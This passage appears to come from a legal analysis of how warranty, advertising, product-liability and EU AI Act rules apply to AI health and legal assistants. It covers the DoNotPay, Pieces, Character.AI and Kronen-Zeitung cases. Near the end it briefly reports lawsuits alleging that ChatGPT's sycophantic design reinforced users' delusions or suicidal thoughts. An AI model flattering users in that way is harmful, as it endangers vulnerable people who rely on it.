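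The directive also restricts disclaimers. A seller can fall below these expectations only if it specifically told the consumer about the shortcoming and the consumer expressly and separately accepted it. For a health assistant, that might mean a separate tick box beside the words "may fail to recognise a heart attack", which few sellers would want to include. The remedies are more limited. The consumer can have the product corrected, pay less or end the contract, but national law governs compensation for the damage to his heart.

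### Puffery, descriptions and measurable promises

The value of a seller's statement to a buyer depends on how specific the statement is. Puffery is praise that no test could disprove. A description covers what the product is or does, and a measurable promise specifies a result that someone can check. The table sorts some real phrases into these three types, though courts could reasonably disagree about the middle rows.

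| Phrase | Product | Kind of statement | What a buyer could demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| "support that people can trust" | ChatGPT Health | Puffery | Very little |
| "legal-grade" | Astra for Law | Puffery or a thin description | Perhaps suitability for legal work |
| evaluated "against clinical standards" | ChatGPT Health | Description of testing | That the evaluation took place |
| "robot lawyer" | DoNotPay | Description | Legal work of roughly a lawyer's quality |
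| "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" | Lexis+ AI | Measurable promise | No false linked citations |

The slogan "free of hallucinations" is easier to disprove than "supports your care". If a legal research tool sold under the first slogan invents a single case, a lawyer needs only a screenshot to show that the seller broke its promise. The seller would then have to argue that the slogan has a narrower meaning, as LexisNexis did.

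The claim that a health assistant "supports your care" is hard to disprove. An assistant that told a man having a heart attack to rest may have supported his care well for the rest of the year by explaining his test results and reminding him to take his pills. Yet he could easily have trusted that claim more than a lawyer trusted a legal research tool advertised as "free of hallucinations", because lawyers have been hearing about cases invented by AI since 2023.

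Context can turn a vague slogan into a factual claim. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the slogan was puffery by itself, but became a factual claim when Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought. OpenAI used the phrase "support that people can trust" in the same announcement in which it cited its 260 physicians and its clinical standards. A user could argue that together these statements promise advice that meets clinical standards. OpenAI would answer that its statements about physicians and standards describe how it tested the product, not how often the product is right.

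### When a disclaimer works

Under section 2-316 of the UCC, a seller can remove the implied warranties with a few sentences. A written disclaimer of merchantability must use the word "merchantability" and be conspicuous. A disclaimer of fitness must be in writing and conspicuous, but it can use general language, according to the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (2014). Phrases such as "as is" usually exclude both warranties. AVG had disclaimed merchantability in capital letters, and the court dismissed that part of Rottner's claim.

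Express warranties are harder to remove. A court treats the promise and the disclaimer as consistent if it reasonably can, and otherwise ignores the disclaimer. The drafters wanted to protect buyers from "unexpected and unbargained language of disclaimer", according to the comments on this section from the Hawaii State Legislature. A company that advertises a tool as free of hallucinations therefore can't cancel the promise with a clause that outputs may be inaccurate. The company has a better chance if the buyer, such as a law firm or hospital, signed a contract stating that it contains the whole agreement, because a court may then refuse to consider earlier sales claims.

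A buyer who examined the product before buying it also loses the implied warranties for any defect that the examination should have revealed, and under the comments a professional is expected to notice more in his own field. If a law firm tried a research tool for a month and found that it invented cases, the firm would have a weak claim if the tool later invented another. But a dozen trial questions would probably not reveal an error that occurs once in 500 answers, and under the comments buyers aren't responsible for defects that a simple examination would miss.

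Other rules restrict unfair terms even when they are clearly displayed. Under the UCC, a clause that limits damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumptively unconscionable, but one that limits damages for business losses is not. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Disclaimers therefore protect a company better against claims for financial loss, such as a lawyer's fine, than against claims for physical injury, such as heart damage.

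Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act requires a business to show that a clause excluding liability for negligence is reasonable. In Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025), two Singapore lawyers doubt that a standard disclaimer of AI errors would meet that test. They reason that a Singapore court has already called it negligent for a lawyer to file AI-generated citations without checking them. That reasoning could equally help the company that sold the tool, since it puts the duty to check on the lawyer. Their other argument is stronger. The same Act stops a business from using small print to supply something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected, and customers get many of their expectations from advertising.

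OpenAI's policy on professional advice shows how small print and marketing can diverge. Since 29 October 2025, the company has prohibited using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request and that OpenAI said it had not changed how the model behaves, although some lawyers had celebrated the policy as a ban on legal advice. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who advises on AI, thought OpenAI meant to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, doubted that anyone could yet know whether this would work in court.

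The wording suits a clinic that uses ChatGPT to advise its patients. It fits the man with chest pain poorly, because he is asking for advice rather than providing it. Ten weeks after the policy took effect, OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Health and invited people to connect their medical records. Someone who does so is obviously hoping for tailored answers. OpenAI would do better to rely on its statement that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, because readers see that statement alongside the promises in the launch announcement.

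In July 2026 the owner of a bridal design business sued OpenAI over confidentiality agreements drafted by ChatGPT that she alleges were incomplete. According to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), she says she expected accurate output because she had paid for a premium subscription and OpenAI presented ChatGPT as an assistant. "Assistant" is a weak basis for a warranty, since human assistants make mistakes too. She also alleges that she asked ChatGPT to sign contracts promising to tell the truth, and that it supplied an electronic signature. She wants the court to hold OpenAI to that promise. Sellers commonly protect themselves with clauses stating who has authority to make promises for them, and the UCC's drafters accepted such clauses.

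### Evidence before the advertisement

Few people will sue over a $20 subscription, so public authorities do much of the policing of advertising claims. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the decision to buy or use a product.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The rule dates from a 1972 case about Pfizer's sunburn remedy Un-Burn, and the FTC restated it in a 1984 policy statement. A company that advertises a triage assistant as 95% accurate without having tested it breaks the rule on the day the advertisement appears, even if a test the following month finds 96% accuracy.

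The amount of evidence a company needs depends on factors including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would consider adequate. A claim about recognising heart attacks therefore needs much better evidence than a claim about formatting footnotes. If the advertisement mentions tests, the company must have those tests. The advertised purpose does raise a standard here, but it is the standard of proof for the claim, and a company can avoid the cost of meeting it by not making the claim.

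The FTC alleged that DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed at a human lawyer's level or hiring lawyers to check the quality of its work. The company also offered "ironclad" demand letters and contracts, and said it could check a small business's website for breaches of the law, which it did using only the business's email address. Its website quoted the Los Angeles Times as finding the robot lawyer "astonishingly similar" to human ones, but the words came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog that the newspaper hosted. These allegations appear in the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) and the commissioners' statements attached to it.

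DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The commissioners unanimously approved the final order in January 2025. The FTC says the order requires the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay may not advertise that any of its online products works like a lawyer or another professional unless it has competent and reliable evidence, so it would also need to test a product it advertised as a "robot doctor". The order does not require DoNotPay to improve its legal documents, so the company can sell the same ones if it describes them more modestly.

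In September 2024, the month of the DoNotPay complaint, Texas settled a case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for drafting summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, and the Texas attorney general alleged that the product was less accurate than that. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

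A rate of 0.001% is one in 100,000. If Pieces was counting summaries, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 of them without finding a single critical hallucination to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for this test, but someone with medical training would have had to compare each sampled summary with the patient's record. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software had no practical way to do that.

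The settlement included no civil penalty. The National Law Review reports that, for five years, the accuracy figures in Pieces' marketing must match an independent auditor's findings. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that its hallucination rate was accurate and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

The FTC's case against Workado, which began in April 2025, concerns a tool sold for a broader purpose than the one it was built for. Workado advertised software that could tell AI-written text from human writing with "98 percent" accuracy. Independent testing on general-purpose text found 53%, close to chance, according to the FTC. The agency alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing effectively, although Workado claimed to have developed the tool on blog posts and Wikipedia entries too. The final order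 prohibits accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence, the FTC reports. The standard for such evidence is still developing for AI systems, but it will probably include information about how the company trained and tested the model, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025).

The FTC has also acted on claims of perfection. It obtained an order against IntelliVision for advertising, without adequate support, that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias. A company that advertises legal software as "free of hallucinations" should expect the same treatment.

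These cases can benefit business customers as well as consumers. In May 2026 the FTC acted against three companies over "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly used AI to target people based on what they said near their phones. The service did not listen to anyone. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The largest company agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the FTC is prepared to act on AI claims that harm businesses, which include hospitals and law firms. An $18 million judgment against Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses, mainly concerned false claims about how much money buyers would make.

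### How a vague seller owes less

Each of these cases began with a specific claim by a company. In a comment to the FTC from the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) treats it as settled that "express, falsifiable" claims about AI can be grounds for enforcement. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, made the corresponding concession in the DoNotPay case that he did not object to a company that would "honestly advertise a system that provides something less".

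The FTC proposed in July 2026 to apply the same approach to AI systems generally. Under its draft policy statement, a company can break the law by misrepresenting how likely its system is to give wrong answers, or by secretly designing the system to pursue aims that users wouldn't expect, DiResta explains. Wrong answers alone don't break the law. A company can change what users expect by disclosing a system's real aims, but it can't bury the disclosure in its terms of service, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* adds that the disclosure must be more prominent the further the truth is from what users would assume. A health assistant that misses emergencies is far from what users would assume. But the draft mainly concerns deliberate steering, especially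 for ideological reasons, and a missed heart attack is usually an ordinary mistake.

The FTC has also become less willing to act against general tools over what people might do with them. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service that customers could use to produce fake reviews. The order had barred Rytr from offering any service advertised as a generator of reviews. The FTC decided the complaint had not shown a violation, because Rytr had not deceived anyone itself and had no reason to know that its customers would.

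Advertising law can discourage companies from publishing useful figures. Pieces now has to support its error rate with an auditor's findings, while a competitor that advertises "summaries clinicians love" has no figure to support. A hospital would learn more from Pieces' number, even if it were somewhat optimistic, than from the competitor's slogan. Regulators can reduce this problem by treating a product's name and marketing as an implied claim about how well it works. The FTC did this with "robot lawyer", though it would be harder to do with "assistant".

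The EU directive requires a product to do what others of its type normally do, so a seller can't lower that minimum just by saying less about the product. The American implied warranty of merchantability is similar, but it applies only where the UCC does and the seller hasn't disclaimed it. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra covers almost any business task but makes no specific claim about chest pain. An American who asks the model about his symptoms would therefore get little help from warranty or advertising law.

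## Product liability: when a wrong answer is a defect

Product liability could help that user more than warranty law does, because it requires neither a specific promise from the company nor proof of carelessness. The advertised purpose bears mostly on whether the product is defective, since people expect more safety from a product whose maker sells it for dangerous work. But the seller of a chatbot can object that a wrong answer is information, which courts in both Europe and the United States have been reluctant to call a product.

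### What counts as a defect in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's phone or on the seller's servers. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved that date one day earlier. Assistants already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive unless their maker substantially modifies them. A software update can count as a substantial modification if it makes the product riskier and changes its purpose or performance in a way the maker didn't foresee in its first risk assessment. Adding a health service to a general assistant might qualify.

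Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. According to the recitals, the introductory notes that help courts interpret the EU directive, the test is what the public at large may expect, regardless of what the particular victim believed. The recitals also distinguish safety from fitness for use, so a legal research tool that misses half the relevant cases may be useless without being defective in this sense.

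Article 7 lists circumstances that a court must consider, beginning with the product's presentation. For ChatGPT Health, that would include the name, the announcement about 260 physicians and the statement that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. This disclaimer would protect OpenAI less than a disclaimer can under American warranty law, because the recitals don't let warnings, however complete, cure an otherwise defective product. A warning can still affect what the public expects, particularly if it appears when users describe symptoms and tells them what to do instead.

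The court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. This includes the use the maker describes, the ordinary use that follows from the design, any use that lawful and predictable behaviour could lead to, and misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI has published the number of people who ask ChatGPT about their health, so it could hardly call a question about chest pain unforeseeable. The man who opened the general assistant therefore has a claim too, though he may be entitled to expect less from it. The public can probably expect any widely used assistant to recognise pressure in the chest with an aching arm. It is less clear whether people can expect a general assistant to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis from symptoms alone.

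Article 7 also takes into account the needs of a product's intended users. Advice to eat 500 fewer calories a day is ordinary for many adults who want to lose weight, but it is dangerous for the people Tessa, the eating disorder charity's chatbot, was meant to help. A court could treat this advice as a sign of a defect in Tessa but not in a fitness app. Considering users' needs might help a company that sells a tool for lawyers, because the company can assume that its users know how to check a citation.

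When a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", a separate provision of Article 7 requires courts to take into account any failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. Epic's sepsis model, which missed most sepsis patients in the Michigan test, is a close match because hospitals used it to catch a dangerous condition early. A product advertised for spotting medical emergencies would be similar. ChatGPT Health is a harder case because it also explains test results and helps people prepare for appointments. Its crisis banner exists to prevent harm, but the provision refers to the product's purpose, and the banner is one feature of a much larger product. Even for an alarm, one failure doesn't automatically prove a defect, because the public may know that no alarm catches everything.

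Under Article 7, a claimant cannot prove a defect merely by pointing to a better product, including a later update. If GPT-5.5 recognises asthma emergencies that an earlier model missed, the patient still has to show that the earlier model was less safe than people could expect at the time.

### Losses and proof under the directive

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, personal injury, damaged property and lost data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. Purely financial loss is not covered, which makes a large difference to the three users who received wrong answers. Each claimant in the table is assumed to have proved that a defect caused the loss.

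| Loss | Can the person recover under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Heart damage after an assistant advised rest | Yes |
| Wages the patient loses while recovering | Yes, because the loss follows from the injury |
| Family photographs that an AI agent deletes, with no backup | Yes, for the resulting material loss |
| A lawyer's fine for citing an invented case | No |
| Money a client loses because the court rejects the motion | No |
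| Months a doctoral student spends correcting a review | No |

The lawyer and the client may still sue under national rules on contracts or fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. The European Parliament was divided in October over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). For now, the patient has a much better claim than the litigant, even if the same model made both mistakes.

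The patient's main practical difficulty is proof, because the company holds the test results. Under Article 9, once he has shown that his claim is plausible, the court must be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, such as a bottle exploding, caused the injury. This last presumption may help him less, because a chatbot that wrongly tells a man to rest looks the same as it does when it gives good advice.

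Another presumption, which suits AI better, applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. He doesn't have to explain how the model works or why that makes the case hard to prove. An asthma patient could cite the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed in the *Nature Medicine* test. The man with chest pain would need other evidence, because none of the missed emergencies was a heart attack.

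The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also use the development risk defence, by proving that the best scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. The defence would rarely work for invented citations or missed emergencies, because they are so well documented, but it could work for a failure that nobody had seen before.

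Under the directive, nothing in the terms of service or any other contract can limit liability to the injured person. His own fault can reduce his compensation, for example if the assistant told him to call an ambulance and he went to bed instead. The company also remains liable for defects introduced by later software updates under its control. That rule would have helped in a case like Tessa's, where the firm running the chatbot added generative AI after the trial.

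Patients need national statutes to use these rights, and many governments are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries with finished laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. It found no known progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, explains that the German law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

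The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian patient injured on 10 December would have to rely on Austria's 1988 statute, although the courts would have to interpret it in line with the new directive as far as the statute's wording allowed. Even when all the national laws are in place, they will differ slightly. For example, Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep excluding the development risk defence, while Germany keeps the defence except for genetic engineering.

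### The horseradish case

All of this assumes that a bad answer can make a product defective. The main authority against that is a 2021 ruling on health advice in a newspaper. On 31 December 2016, the Austrian *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a herbal remedy for rheumatic pain in its daily health column. The columnist, an expert in herbal medicine, advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when he should have written minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction.

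She sued the publisher under the 1985 directive, and the Austrian Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A defect has to concern the product's own characteristics, such as its presentation or use. The newspaper was only the medium for the advice, which was a service the directive did not cover. The columnist's expertise made no difference. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault. The article *Product Liability for Information products?* supports the result, but not all of the court's arguments for it.

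The new directive contains a similar exclusion. According to one of its recitals, information is not a product, so the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A company could argue that this settles the matter, because the man read bad advice on a screen just as the Austrian reader read it on paper. It could add that personalised advice, like a doctor's consultation, is even more like a service than a newspaper column is. The directive doesn't apply to services as such.

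The claimant has the better argument, at least for a health assistant. The exclusion of information appears in a recital, while Article 4 defines software as a product without any exception for software that gives advice. The recital's own examples are files whose content was fixed before the customer opened them. Correcting the wrong word in the *Kronen-Zeitung*'s column would not have changed the newspaper as a physical product. But a health assistant generates its advice by running, and if it routinely misses heart attacks, the software is bad at the job its maker sells it to do. The directive also covers software supplied as an online service, so the company can't avoid the directive by calling its assistant a service.

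Other parts of the directive would make little sense if information never counted. Under the recitals, the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system can be a component of the product. A smoke alarm also works by informing people, and one that stayed silent during a fire would be defective even though it failed only to inform them.

Some chatbot answers are closer to the newspaper. If the assistant finds a published article on horseradish and accurately reproduces its misprint, the mistake came from the article, and the software worked as designed. If the assistant invents the advice or ignores the man's symptoms, the mistake came from the software. A system that summarises search results will often repeat its sources' mistakes and add its own, and its logs may be the only way to tell them apart. Courts have not decided where to draw this line, since the directive does not yet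 apply to any product.

### American defect tests and advertising

American product liability is mostly state law, and many of the suits against OpenAI are in California. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), a claimant can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the company then has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. Many other states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger.

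Advertising matters under the consumer expectations test because ordinary people learn from it what a product can do. Since Soule v. General Motors (1994), though, California courts have reserved this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Jurors know without expert testimony that a health assistant should take chest pressure seriously. If the case involved advice about a patient's carbon dioxide level, they would need a medical expert to judge it, and a judge might require the risk-benefit test instead.

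Advertising can help the seller under the risk-benefit test. The man could propose a simple alternative design in which the assistant tells anyone with his symptoms to call an ambulance. A general assistant would lose little by adopting it, because people don't buy one mainly to tell heart attacks from heartburn. A health assistant would lose more, since correctly reassuring people is part of its value, and its seller could argue that too many false alarms would make it useless. That argument would be weak for classic symptoms like the man's but stronger for vaguer ones.

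An asthma patient would have unusually good evidence of a safer alternative, because the six general models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested did much better than ChatGPT Health on the asthma case that included measurements. If those models or their methods were available when OpenAI designed the health product, OpenAI would struggle to argue that a safer response was impractical.

Another American rule makes the advertisement itself the basis of the claim. In 1930 a man named Baxter bought a Ford from a dealer in Washington state. Ford's printed material described the windscreen as shatterproof glass that would not fly or shatter "under the hardest impact". A pebble from a passing car broke the windscreen, and a splinter destroyed his left eye. Baxter had no contract with Ford, but in Baxter v. Ford Motor Co. (1932) the Washington Supreme Court allowed him to rely on Ford's statements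 because an ordinary buyer couldn't test the glass himself. After a second trial, the court upheld his award and ruled that Ford was liable even if nobody made a better windscreen.

Section 402B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts later generalised this rule. A seller of goods who misrepresents an important fact about them to the public is liable for physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relied on the statement. The seller is liable even if it believed the statement and took every care, and the consumer doesn't have to prove a defect. In Hauter v. Zogarts (1975), the California Supreme Court applied the rule to a golf training toy whose seller had promised on the packaging that it was completely safe and that the ball would not hit the player. The ball hit a 13-year-old boy on the head and caused brain damage.

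For AI, the second Baxter decision matters as much as the first. A company that advertised an assistant as never missing a heart attack could not defend itself by proving that every other model sometimes missed one. But companies seldom make such promises about health. The most specific promises, such as "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", come from sellers of legal tools, and section 402B covers only physical harm, so it would be of little use to a lawyer who lost money. The man with chest pain was physically harmed, but he probably relied on a promise like "support that people can trust", which is too vague to qualify.

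### Charts, mushrooms and chatbots

Courts in the United States have also long considered whether information can be a product. Jeppesen, a publisher of aviation charts, sold pilots a chart of the approach to Las Vegas that showed the descent from above and from the side. The two drawings appeared to have the same scale, but one covered five times the distance of the other. After a fatal crash, a federal appeals court held in Aetna v. Jeppesen (1981) that the chart was a defective product, even though its words and figures were correct.

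In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), the same court refused to extend that reasoning to a book. Two people had become critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. The court held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product. It said a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use a compass. The judges worried that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. But they suggested in passing that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might count as a product.

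A chatbot can resemble either the chart or the book. Its essay on the history of mushroom gathering is much like a chapter of the encyclopaedia, but when it takes a man's symptoms and tells him how urgently he needs care, it works more like an instrument. Advertising could therefore affect whether the law treats the chatbot as a product at all, as well as how safe it has to be. A seller that presents its assistant as a tool for one practical task makes it easier to compare with the compass. The concern about free expression is also weaker when the output goes to one person who asked whether to call an ambulance.

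The best-known American ruling on chatbots depends on a different distinction, between a product's design and its content. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI intensively, died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed.

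According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), the judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design, but not the ideas and expressions within it. The alleged design defects included characters that imitated human mannerisms, a failure to confirm users' ages and no way to report problems. The judge reasoned that even if the boy's conversations had hurt him, the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible. She also allowed claims against Google as a component maker because it had allegedly contributed technology to the app. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies a model to someone else's health app might be liable along with the app's maker.

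The distinction is hard to apply to wrong answers. A chatbot's statement that the man has strained a muscle looks like content. He would do better to argue that the company built a health assistant that could not reliably recognise an emergency and escalate it. The lawyer with the invented case could similarly argue that the product should have checked whether cited cases exist, though his loss would still be only financial. With enough effort, claimants can describe almost any bad answer as a design fault, so courts will probably want them to name the missing safeguard. That would put more legal pressure on companies to add checks and escalation than to improve general accuracy.

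The Garcia ruling has limited authority. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*, which describes the product question as still open. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) says the court agreed that Character.AI was a product. The two accounts are compatible because the judge decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would support a claim.

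Courts have also disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. According to McWaters and Stubblefield, a California state court ruled in 2023 that they are not, while a federal court ruled the same year that some of their functions could be. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over features that harmed young users, even though the court had declined to extend product liability to the platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A user of a health assistant could likewise lose on strict liability and still win on negligence.

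The next rulings may come from the coordinated ChatGPT cases in California, which include Winters' suit. Their official title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", is not a ruling, though McWaters and Stubblefield take it as a sign that courts are receptive to these claims. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, and the National Law Review predicts that this description will be decisive if the court accepts it. Many of the plaintiffs allege that a "sycophantic design" reinforced delusions or suicidal thoughts, which is easier to describe as a design defect than a single mistaken diagnosis is.

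### Whether strict liability helps claimants in the UK

British claimants face the same uncertainty about software. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, and the barrister Harry Lambert argues in Outer Temple's *The ChatBot will see you now* that it should cover ChatGPT Health. He relies on The Software Incubator, a case about commercial agents in which the courts accepted that software supplied electronically could be goods. But that case concerned permanent licences, and a chatbot subscription is much closer to the temporary access that the court in LivePerson treated as a service.

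Lambert thinks that, even if the Act applies, it may favour companies more than negligence law does. A product is defective under the Act if its safety is not what "persons generally are entitled to expect", taking account of the company's marketing and warnings. Medical products carry some risk, so a court may ask whether the software makes errors abnormally often. Lambert recounts an argument that it would be wrong to call a program unsafe if it raises more false alarms about skin cancer than a GP but finds more early cancers.

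In a negligence claim, a company would find it harder to defend one bad answer by pointing to its system's good average performance. Lambert cites a 2017 High Court case, Muller v King's College Hospital, which distinguishes choosing a treatment from making a diagnosis. Doctors can reasonably disagree about treatment, but in a pure diagnosis case the judge decides whether the answer was wrong and, if it was, whether the mistake was negligent. Lambert also doubts that a general disclaimer would protect a company that had given a specific diagnosis. He compares such a company to a surveyor who certifies a building as sound and then tells the buyer to check the foundations.

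His argument depends on a court comparing the answer with a competent doctor's. If the court instead asked whether the developer had been careful, a company whose system missed fewer heart attacks than doctors do would probably win under either law. Strict liability helps a patient more when the product is unusually dangerous even though the company took care, or when the patient can't find out how the company built it.

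Companies can also defend a product under the Act by arguing that a trained person must check its output. Lambert considers this perhaps the biggest obstacle for claimants. The defence is reasonable for software that advises radiologists but poor for an assistant that patients use alone.

The law will differ in Northern Ireland, which has to implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A patient in Belfast should then be able to rely on a law that expressly covers online software and on the presumptions that make a claim easier to prove. A patient in Liverpool who gets the same answer from the same assistant will still have to argue that the assistant is a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

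## Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties before a system goes on sale, whereas product liability law applies once a product has hurt someone. The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system is usually classed as high-risk because of the purpose its provider states.

### How a stated purpose becomes a duty

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies that use in its instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A slogan on the provider's website therefore counts as part of that specification. The provider must work out the system's risk class before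 selling it, without waiting to see how people use it.

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first covers systems that are regulated products, or safety components of such products, if an outside body must assess the product before sale, as with some medical devices. The second covers systems whose purpose appears in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice.

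Article 6(3) exempts systems on that list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare material for someone else's assessment. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never covers profiling, which in EU data protection law includes automated predictions about a person's health, so few triage tools could qualify. A provider also cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

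Suppose a company sells a chatbot that sorts messages to a mental health crisis service by urgency. The draft guidelines treat this use as high-risk, and four articles of the Act set most of the company's duties.

- Article 9 requires it to identify the chatbot's risks and reduce them until what remains is acceptable. Before sale, it must test the chatbot against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance and that suit the purpose.
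- Article 13 requires instructions that state the intended purpose, the accuracy to expect and any known circumstances that could lower it.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets staff understand the chatbot's limits, override it and stop it. Staff must also be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.
- Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the chatbot's life. The company must declare that level, and the measures behind it, in the instructions.

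None of these articles sets a numerical accuracy threshold. Article 8 ties compliance to the intended purpose and the state of the art, and the Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. The same model could therefore be accurate enough to mark a vocabulary test but not to sort messages from people in crisis.

The company chooses the measure as well as the threshold, and a poor choice can hide the errors that matter most. If 20 of every 1,000 messages come from people in immediate danger, a chatbot that misses all 20 and sorts the rest correctly is 98% accurate. A regulator could reject that figure as unsuited to the purpose, because the crisis service bought the chatbot to find those 20 people. Technical standards may settle which measures to use, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had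 published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

A person who depends on an AI system may never see its declared accuracy. The Act treats instructions as information for deployers, and someone who uses a system privately is not a deployer. A crisis service that deploys a system would get the accuracy figures, but a man at home who asks a health assistant about his chest would have no clear right to them under Article 13.

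Article 9 could require a system to decline or escalate, although these articles don't mention either. A provider must reduce known risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and passing a doubtful message to a human is usually feasible. Article 20 continues the provider's duties after sale. A provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. A published test showing that a high-risk system misses emergencies could give the provider such a reason.

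### Misuse that a provider should expect

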